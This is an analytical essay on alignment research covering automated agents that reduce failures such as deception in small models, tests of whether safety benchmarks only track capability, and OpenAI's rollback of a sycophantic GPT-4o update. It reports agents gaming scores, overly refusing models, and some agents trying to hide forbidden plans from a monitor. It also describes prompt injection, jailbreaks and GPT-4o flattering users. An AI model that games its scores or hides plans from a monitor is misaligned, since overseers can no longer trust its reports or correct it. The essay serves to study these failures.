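Once a failure has a good test, researchers can have AI agents search for a fix. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten common failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models. Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow, and Wen and Kirchner had taken part in the April experiment on weak supervision. Their rules come close to a formal version of "no added capability". The agents could not copy behaviour from stronger models, and an automatic check rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on three general tests.

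### The search and its rules

For each failure, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks and an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the published research. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent did the following:

1. It read the survey and the leaderboard, and chose a method.
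2. It wrote a short paper describing the method, which it could not change once the results came in.
3. It submitted its code to a monitor, also a copy of Claude Opus 4.8.
4. It trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. It sent the trained model to a separate evaluator, which returned scores but no test questions.

The monitor rejected training data from the benchmarks, the agent itself or any larger model, so a method could not succeed by having the small model imitate Claude. Instead, 74% of the methods used the small model's own outputs. The ban may have had a gap, because 88% of the methods also used public datasets. One of these, UltraChat, consists of conversations that ChatGPT generated, so a method that trained on its replies would have been indirectly imitating a stronger model.

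The researchers also skipped any benchmark on which the untrained model scored below 0.05 out of 1, since the model might lack the ability to do better. This is a sensible precaution, but the threshold is too low to show that a model could already behave well throughout the test.

### Scoring a fix

Chen and colleagues measure progress on each benchmark by the closed fraction:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

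A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The measure resembles PGR, but its ceiling is always a perfect score. If training makes the model worse, the fraction is negative.

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. The hypothetical fixes below all have the same ordinary average, but the geometric mean is highest for the one that helps on every benchmark.

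| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even fix | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Uneven fix | 80% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Narrow fix | 60% | 45% | 0% | 35% | 0% |

A fix that leaves any benchmark at or below its starting score scores zero overall, no matter how much it improves the others. An agent therefore gains little by perfecting its best benchmark while neglecting its worst.

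To test whether using several benchmarks mattered, the researchers gave one team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, a failure in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two others that agents normally had to improve, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other, so it would have scored zero under the usual rule. Yet it also closed 69.4% of the gap on the held-out benchmark for prompt injection, so a narrow fix can evidently do well on a held-out benchmark that happens to suit it.

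A larger experiment on jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) gave a similar result. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and their winning methods barely changed average scores on benchmarks the teams had not seen. Some methods that the researchers rejected had raised scores by making the model refuse far more harmless requests.

### Results across the ten failures

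The table gives the best method's geometric mean in each main run and the size of the larger model on which the researchers later tried a leading method.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Says something it has shown it knows to be false | 82% | 4.5× |
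| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
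| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

The percentages do not show which failures are easiest to fix in general, because the models and benchmarks differ from row to row. Each percentage is also the best of many noisy scores, usually from 150 or more methods, so it is partly due to luck.

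The held-out benchmarks tested for the same kind of failure in new material. For prompt injection, the agents had worked with simple text tasks, while the held-out test had the model use software tools. The test for power seeking was less demanding, since it used new games from the same collection. In all ten cases, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model.

The researchers then took the leading method with the best held-out score and tested it with Petri, an auditing tool. In a Petri audit, one AI model invents a situation and tries to provoke the failure over one, three or five turns of conversation. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. These ratings were not used to choose a method in the main runs, so they are the best evidence that the fixes did more than raise benchmark scores. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure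 and conversation length.

The improvements varied a lot in size. In three-turn audits, the rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the rating for deception only fell from 7.5 to 5.7. The deception method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but in open conversation it left the model slightly above the middle of the scale. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well (5.4). The later part of the deception search apparently raised benchmark scores without making the model noticeably more honest with an auditor.

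The gains also held on the larger models, some of which came from a different company. For example, a power-seeking fix for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also worked on a 14-billion-parameter Phi model. The researchers repeated the training on each new model, so only the training recipe carried over. Success on a different model is better evidence of generality than success on a second dataset would be, although 14 billion parameters is still small.

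In separate week-long runs, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The best acceptable methods scored 22% for the smaller model and 39% for the larger one on a modified geometric mean. Another method for the smaller model reached 48%, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. Within the limits of the audit, the agents could usually reduce all ten behaviours together, but balancing safety against helpfulness was harder.

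### What one fix changed

The winning method against deception worked on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it may give a different answer if the user offers a $200 tip for an answer they like, or if it must continue a document that names Sydney as the capital. The benchmarks count this as lying because the model contradicts a belief it has already stated.

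The method collects the model's answers to plain questions and uses them as the correct answers for harder prompts. It builds 2,000 to 2,600 examples of these kinds:

| Prompt | Target reply |
|---|---|
| A plain question | The model's original answer |
| The same question with a bribe or other pressure | The same answer |
| A document to continue that contains a false statement | A correction of a few words, then the model's own answer |
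| The same document with a true statement instead | The model's own answer, without a correction |
| A question that asks for a particular format | An answer in that format |
| An ordinary instruction | The model's original reply |

The true and false documents are meant to stop the model from learning to contradict everything it reads. They differ only in the planted fact, so the model has to use what it knows to decide whether a correction is needed. The format examples are meant to keep it from ignoring legitimate instructions along with manipulative ones.

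Training changes only the model's attention layers, which control how it uses earlier parts of the text. The method learns small additions to these layers and merges them into the existing parameters at the end. The feed-forward layers stay unchanged because earlier research had found that they play a large part in recalling facts. The aim is a model that retains the same facts but reports them consistently. Chen and colleagues tested this through the model's behaviour and did not trace the change inside the network, so the explanation of why the method works is still a hypothesis that the agent wrote before training.

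There is independent evidence that the method elicits knowledge the model already has instead of adding more. In an earlier experiment, researchers copied Gemma-2-2B's internal activity on plain prompts into its processing of prompts that pressured it. The model's resistance to the pressure rose from 49% to 86%, though it received no new information about the subject. The training examples also take their answers from the model itself, so they are unlikely to have taught it much geography.

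Later work has also used a model's own abilities to align it. In *SIGMA*, Gatys and Cheng (2026) gave a model a written description of the desired behaviour and had it write its own training conversations about ethical dilemmas. Its score fell from 22.6 to 14.8 on a test of harmful behaviour by agents, and from 79.1 to 3.8 on another test of misaligned behaviour. They report that it retained its general capability.

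### A check that looks only for losses

In the August study, the capability check used 300 exam questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit. The evaluator calculated a 95% confidence interval for each score, a range that allows for chance in which questions were selected. It rejected a method if the range after training was entirely below the range before training.

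With so few questions, the ranges are wide. A model that gets 70% of 200 questions right has a range of about 64% to 76%, and its score would have to fall to about 57% before the old and new ranges stopped overlapping. Chen and colleagues calculate that drops of less than roughly 11 to 13 points pass the check. They acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in capability but can't show that capability stayed the same.

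Several of the winning methods came close to the limit. IFEval scores fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. One of those five was the deception fix, even though the agent had included the format examples to prevent such a drop. The reward-hacking fix also lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. These are substantial alignment taxes for methods that passed a test of preserved capability. When Chen and colleagues revised the paper, they dropped "reliably" from its title and changed "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving" it.

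The check also has no upper limit. MMLU scores stayed the same or rose in eight of the ten cases, and a method that raised them by 15 points would have passed. A developer has no reason to turn down such an improvement, but a project that claims to improve alignment without adding capability needs a limit in both directions, or at least a report of any gains. This matters more if a safety benchmark partly measures general capability, because a more capable model would then appear safer.

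The other rules make a large hidden gain unlikely, because half an hour of training, mostly on a small model's own answers, leaves little opportunity to learn new skills. If capability means the best performance a model can reach, these limits on training are stronger evidence against a large gain than the check itself. Abilities that the three tests leave out, such as programming, could still have improved or worsened.

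### The comparison with 28 researchers

In the study, 28 paid participants with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety also submitted 30 ideas for fixing seven of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost roughly $130 in model use, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

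Anthropic gave deception as an example, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. The gap between the best methods was much smaller, with Anthropic stating that Claude's top method performed 20% better than the top human proposal. Both had the same central idea, which was to train the model to stick to its own honest answers under pressure.

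The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their proposals, whereas the agents typically tried 150 methods or more and learned from each result. The lack of feedback was a severe handicap because an idea that improved two benchmarks but slightly worsened a third scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the results as a direct comparison between researchers and agents, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

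In a fairer test, agents started from the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. They did about as well in both. This suggests that they did not need a person to suggest a good method for these problems, perhaps because the published literature already contained one. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published approach.

### From small models to Claude Opus 4.8

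The researchers also tried the process on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. The agent was Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model that scores 156 on an index of general capability, compared with 158 for Opus 4.8. The agent could create training data but not change the training method.

In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. This result is more encouraging than April's, when the agents' method made no clear difference to a production model.

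But here the agent used Petri audits to guide its search, and the 65% comes from Petri too. In the main experiments the audits were an independent check, and this experiment had no such check. Anthropic's estimate that the solution was about 15,000 times as efficient as its production procedure is also hard to interpret, because that procedure has to cover much more than these ten failures. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well want to do next.

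### Easy to measure, easy to supervise

Cotra wanted researchers to choose tasks for which good supervision was scarce, but Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks, partly because this made the work safer to automate. If an agent's method does not work, the benchmark score will usually show it. Bowkis and colleagues explain that this safeguard disappears on harder problems because, when agents work to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes are mostly those the reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect AI systems with shared training to make similar mistakes. That concern applies here to some extent, since Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, and conducted and judged the audits.

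Three case studies from Arcadia Impact, in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, found that the scores agents try to raise often fail to capture the intent of an alignment task. Using several benchmarks reduces this problem, but people can only write benchmarks for failures they already know about.

Companies have good reason to pay for this kind of repair, because customers and regulators can see the same benchmark results. The process can also be used for purposes other than alignment. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that carry out general post-training from public data for about $12,000, and suggests they could be used for any behaviour that a computer can score. Such a system could improve a model's honesty or its sales technique, depending on which is scored.

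The agents in the August study also tried to raise their scores dishonestly. A monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, and the researchers excluded 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some attempts did more than one of these things. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

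The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. A future agent might not reveal them, and because its job would be to train the next model, its undetected cheating could do more damage than inflating a score.

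## Testing whether safety scores only track capability

The August 2026 experiments judged each fix by safety benchmarks and checked separately for large losses of capability. But some safety benchmarks may themselves partly measure capability. A test of truthfulness, for example, favours a model that knows more facts. A developer could then train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety. Some researchers call this safetywashing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to find out which benchmarks allow it. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs.

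### Turning benchmark scores into a correlation

The method compares many models with one another:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K. Rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, which stops a test with widely spread scores from dominating.
2. Find the first principal component. This is the set of weights for the tests that spreads the models' weighted totals as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Each model's weighted total is its capability score.
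3. Rank the models by capability score and again by a safety benchmark, on which higher always means safer. Calculate how well the two rankings agree.
4. Repeat the third step with training compute in place of the capability score. Ren and colleagues had figures or estimates for 21 of the models.

A single component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores, so a model that does well on one capability test usually does well on the others. The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which for n models without ties is:

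rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

It is 100% if the two rankings are identical, around 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other. Here are invented scores for five models.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Safety test 1 | Safety test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.89 | 30 | 62 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.45 | 45 | 58 |
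| C | 55 | 20 | −0.72 | 48 | 55 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 0.95 | 60 | 41 |
| E | 85 | 50 | 2.12 | 70 | 66 |

Because there are only two capability tests and their scores tend to rise together, the tests get equal weights of about 0.71. Model A is 1.26 standard deviations below average in knowledge and 1.41 below in mathematics, so its capability score is 0.71 × (−1.26 − 1.41), or about −1.89.

The capability ranking, from weakest to strongest, is A, C, B, D, E. The ranking on safety test 1 is the same except that B and C are swapped. Each is one place off, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 90%. On safety test 2, A and D are each three places off, so the squared differences add up to 18 and the correlation is 10%.

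### Which benchmarks followed capability

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The table gives some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long stories | 88.8% | 91.6% |
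| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversations that a model judge rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
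| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks that a program generates | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

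About half of the benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability, including MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. These two rate answers by human or model preferences, much as a reward model does in RLHF. The negative correlation for WMDP was almost inevitable, because a model with more knowledge of biology also has more knowledge that could be misused.

The name of a benchmark's research area did not reliably indicate whether its scores tracked capability. Researchers describe both ANLI and jailbreak tests as tests of adversarial robustness. ANLI, a set of language questions chosen because they fooled earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5% with capability, while all three jailbreak tests had negative correlations. The BBQ bias benchmark includes questions with clear answers as a contrast to its ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions had a correlation of 76.8% with capability,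 yet Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety measure.

The 40% line is only a rough cutoff. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 40% among 26 independent models has a 95% range from about 2% to 68%, and the range is probably wider here because models from the same company are not independent. The difference between 89% and −67% is real, but a benchmark at 35% may not differ from one at 45%.

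Ren and colleagues go too far when they use these figures against research on scalable oversight. They conclude that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of improving capability, since scores on QuALITY and GPQA track capability so closely. But the debate experiments with QuALITY stories compared forms of supervision using the same debaters and judges, so a larger model could not have caused the judges' gain. Ren and colleagues know that researchers can hold the model fixed, but they think this norm is too weak to last once a benchmark becomes popular.

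### Newer benchmarks and newer models

The general finding has held up. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

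They looked most closely at BBQ, a bias test. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

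Correlations for particular benchmarks have been much less stable. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared scores on TruthfulQA with scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The correlation was −0.989 across eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but above 0.78 across larger models from several other families. The relationship between sycophancy and model size may be changing in the same way. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one (1.94 against 1.71, where lower is better), but in the next generation the larger models did slightly better (1.46 against 1.53). These models all come from one company, so they are weak evidence of a general trend.

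The choice of models can also create a correlation by chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, first found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests for AI agents, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

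Some benchmarks now report low correlations between safety and capability as a finding. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak relationship between its safety scores and models' ratings on LMArena, and concluded that greater capability does not make models safer by itself. Ren and colleagues had classed LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark, so its votes have been used to measure both alignment and capability. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which concerns human rights in everyday life, compared models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm, where a higher score means safer.

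### Why a correlation cannot judge a training method

Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety scores can rise together even if neither causes the other. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary that accompanied the safetywashing study, made this objection and added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, even WMDP's correlation could turn positive. One of the study's researchers agreed that the correlations aren't causal and might not persist, but defended them as a practical first guess about which problems will remain as models grow.

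That is a reasonable way to choose which problems to work on. But judging a method requires knowing what it did to a particular model, and a rank correlation may not show this at all. Suppose a method adds 15 points to every model's score on safety test 1 in the example above without changing the knowledge and mathematics scores. The models stay in the same order, so the correlation is still 90%, even though the safety method produced the entire gain.

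Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, showed a similar pattern. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, but that its correlation with accuracy showed no major change.

Rank correlations also ignore the size of differences between scores. If five models scored 50.1, 50.2, 50.3, 50.4 and 50.5 in order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but a gain of a tenth of a point would be too small to use in advertising a larger model.

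A low correlation doesn't prove that a safety test is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that assigned scores by coin flips would have a correlation near zero. Wang and colleagues found a less obvious example in R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are safe. One of its measures, specificity, is the share of safe records that a model labels safe. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.16, well under the 40% line, but a program that labels every record safe would get a perfect score. R-Judge's main measure has the opposite fault, since a program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.690 on it, higher than five of the 21 real models.

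*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine of the low-correlation benchmarks and found that, apart from the three jailbreak tests, many barely correlated with one another. If these benchmarks all measured a single quality called safety, their scores would tend to correlate. Desai and colleagues warn against attributing such disagreement to bad design, because safety may consist of several unrelated things. If it does, a developer cannot use one of these benchmarks as a substitute for the rest.

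### Comparing one model before and after

A change in capability can distort a safety score in either direction. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), larger models produced safe plans for robots more often, mainly because more of their plans could be carried out. The share of plans that were safe roughly equaled the share that could be carried out multiplied by a measure of how safely the model tried to plan. If the share that can be carried out rises from 40% to 80% while the other measure stays at 50%, the share of safe plans doubles from 20% to 40%, even though the model is no more cautious.

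AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, has the reverse problem. It scores how much of the task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe, as Wang and colleagues note. Training that made a model worse at carrying out tasks could improve its safety score.

A sound test of an alignment method has to look for both gains and losses:

1. Make two copies of one model. Train one with the method, and give the other the same amount of training on ordinary material. Otherwise the effect of extra training could pass for an effect of the method.
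2. Run the original and both copies on safety tests and on capability tests that the researchers did not use during development. Include any skill that the method might plausibly improve.
3. Give all three models equally good prompts and generous token budgets, since a stingy set-up can hide ability.
4. Decide beforehand how large a change in capability, up or down, would count as negligible, and use enough questions to detect it.

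The fourth step is expensive. Suppose the limit is 3 points either way and a model gets about 70% of questions right. With 200 questions, as on two of the three tests in the August experiments, the 95% range around a measured change is about 9 points on each side, so even a measured change of zero could conceal a substantial gain or loss. With 2,000 questions, it is about 2.8 points on each side, and a measured change of zero would just pass. (Comparing the models' answers question by question would narrow these ranges.)

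If capability does rise, a correlation across models becomes useful again, because its trend line predicts how much the safety score would rise with capability. In the five-model example, the best straight line has safety test 1 rising by about 9.6 points for each unit of capability. If a method raises one model's capability score by half a unit and its safety score by 12 points, the trend predicts about 5 of the 12. The other 7 are a better estimate of the method's effect on safety than the full 12, but still a rough one, because the trend may come partly from other developers' safety training.

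A loss of capability is hard to interpret unless the methods compared reach the same level of safety, since a method can lose little capability just because it did little to make the model safer. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) therefore defines capability cost as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target.

The comparison also needs to be repeated at several model sizes. Canale measured how much training compute it took to correct false answers and risky stated dispositions in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers was nearly the same at every size. For risky stated dispositions, it grew roughly as the square root of model size, about 11-fold over the range. These were small pilots with one training method for each fault, and the compute needed rose faster among the largest models.

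### Honesty instead of truthfulness

Hendrycks prefers goals that exclude capability from the start. He divides truthfulness into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (holding beliefs with the right confidence), and honesty (saying what one believes). Accuracy is a capability, and a model that was very good at finding the truth would be highly useful for capabilities research. He therefore wants safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

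The measure also has to separate calibration from accuracy. In the safetywashing study, the Brier score, a common score for probabilistic predictions, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term, p × (1 − p), where p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. A model with 50% confidence that is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one with 90% confidence that is right nine times in ten. But the second term is 0.25 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better (lower) score.

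*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It puts a model under pressure to make a false statement, for example by asking it to write a press statement for someone who would benefit from a false figure. It then asks the model about the same fact several times without the pressure, to establish what it believes. The model has lied if it contradicted its own belief, whether or not that belief was true. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

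The negative figure may exaggerate the problem. The honesty score counts every answer except a lie as honest, even when the model has no consistent belief. Small models have fewer consistent beliefs, so they have fewer chances to lie. The result is still good evidence that scale alone does not make models more honest. Instructing a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to be honest and truthful also raised its honesty score by 12.2%, and that instruction is unlikely to have taught the model any facts.

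Christiano doubted that honesty work has no side effects, because confident false statements keep companies from using AI in many products. Hendrycks answered that a model can become worth more to customers without becoming generally more capable. If capability means the best performance a model can reach, Hendrycks is right, since a model that stops lying has learned nothing new. But the commercial value Christiano pointed to gives companies a reason to fund honesty research themselves.

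### Should safety researchers avoid side effects?

Hendrycks also argued that researchers should try to affect general capability as little as possible, and listed topics he thought met this standard, such as detecting hidden triggers in models and spotting unusual inputs. In his view, if work on resisting attacks became the best way to improve ordinary accuracy, capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should move to something else.

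Christiano replied that this would give up too much useful work, including robustness and RLHF. He preferred to subtract the harm from the benefit, and would choose a project with 10 units of safety progress and 1 unit of speed-up over one with 1 unit of safety progress and no speed-up. The first project is better if a unit of speed-up does less than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety progress does good.

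Hendrycks accepted that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters. He wanted a stricter rule in practice because researchers who face competitive pressure and have only uncertain estimates can easily persuade themselves that their own project is worth it. This is a good reason to demand measurements, but a weaker one for rejecting every project with a measurable side effect. A before-and-after test also can't measure all the harm that Christiano wanted to subtract, because it measures only the change in one model, and much of the argument over RLHF was about the investment that ChatGPT attracted.

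### Defining alignment research by its character

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks it is a mistake to classify research by its predicted effects, because important discoveries tend to have unforeseen uses in many fields and alignment researchers disagree about which effects would be good. He proposes two other criteria. Alignment research concentrates on a model's worst behaviour, which may be very rare, whereas most machine learning research tries to improve the average. It also tries to understand the thinking inside a model, whereas engineering mainly tries to get the behaviour right. Work that meets both criteria is at the alignment end of a spectrum, and work that meets neither is at the capabilities end. He puts most machine learning research outside the spectrum because it improves narrow applications.

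InstructGPT would presumably fall towards the capabilities end, since it raised the average rating of a model's answers without explaining how the model worked. That differs from Cotra's classification, under which InstructGPT met at least the requirement of not making the model larger.

One critic suggested a simpler test based on whether the researcher's main goal is to make AI aligned. Ngo objected that readers would have to investigate an author's motives before classifying a paper, and that funders would reward people who profess the right beliefs. The critic answered that the test was meant to advise researchers on what to work on, and that funders should judge whether a proposal is useful.

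A funder can apply Ngo's criteria before there are any results. But they are verbal distinctions of the kind that Ren and colleagues found unreliable, and two image recognition tests are a hard case for them. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, and PGD alters pictures slightly to cause mistakes. Both look like tests of a model at its worst, yet ImageNet-A had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy and PGD had a correlation of −41.8%. Ngo could reply that only PGD searches for each model's own weaknesses, while ImageNet-A is a fixed set of hard pictures. That refinement is sensible, but it is much easier to think of once the correlations are known.

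## Commercial incentives in the GPT-4o rollback and Anthropic's training delay

Cotra expected companies to scale up their models, choose easy tasks and settle for narrow methods, leaving the harder alignment work to people with other motives. Two company decisions help test this prediction. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model to improve alignment and security. Neither company simply sacrificed profit for safety, since the flattery had become an embarrassment to OpenAI, and Anthropic's share price rose on the day of its announcement.

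### How user feedback made GPT-4o a flatterer

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI had updated the model several times by repeating parts of its post-training. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

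The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. In a hypothetical example, the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering answer at 0.6, while signals that track users' approval score them at 0.5 and 0.9.

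| Weight on users' approval | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If a change moves 20% of the weight to approval, the frank answer still scores higher. After a second such change, the flattering answer scores higher, and training then makes flattery more common.

OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good. The model did well on tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch covered mainly harm done by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block a release. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

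The only warning came from the staff who try out each model by talking to it. Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had people researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company followed the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

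In 2021, Wentworth warned against judging a model by the same kind of feedback that trained it, as OpenAI later did with GPT-4o. In a sandwiching experiment, the expert testers would have made the final judgment.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT began praising virtually any idea users proposed and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The programmer Simon Willison recalled in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that he had already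 heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem.

Commercial pressure therefore helped cause the failure and end it. OpenAI released the update partly because users liked it, and withdrew it four days later partly because users complained. The fix was easy because OpenAI could restore a working older version and did not need a new alignment method.

Preventing the next case is harder. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users' ratings are good. The second promise matters more, because it commits the company to act on testers' concerns even when no score supports them. But the version that OpenAI restored had not passed a sycophancy test either, because the launch process did not include one. Users notice absurd praise, but they are less likely to complain about an assistant that agrees with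 them slightly too often, and such an assistant may be good for business. Anthropic's agents also reduced sycophancy less than any other failure in the August 2026 experiments, although they were working on a small model.

### Problems that leaders can see

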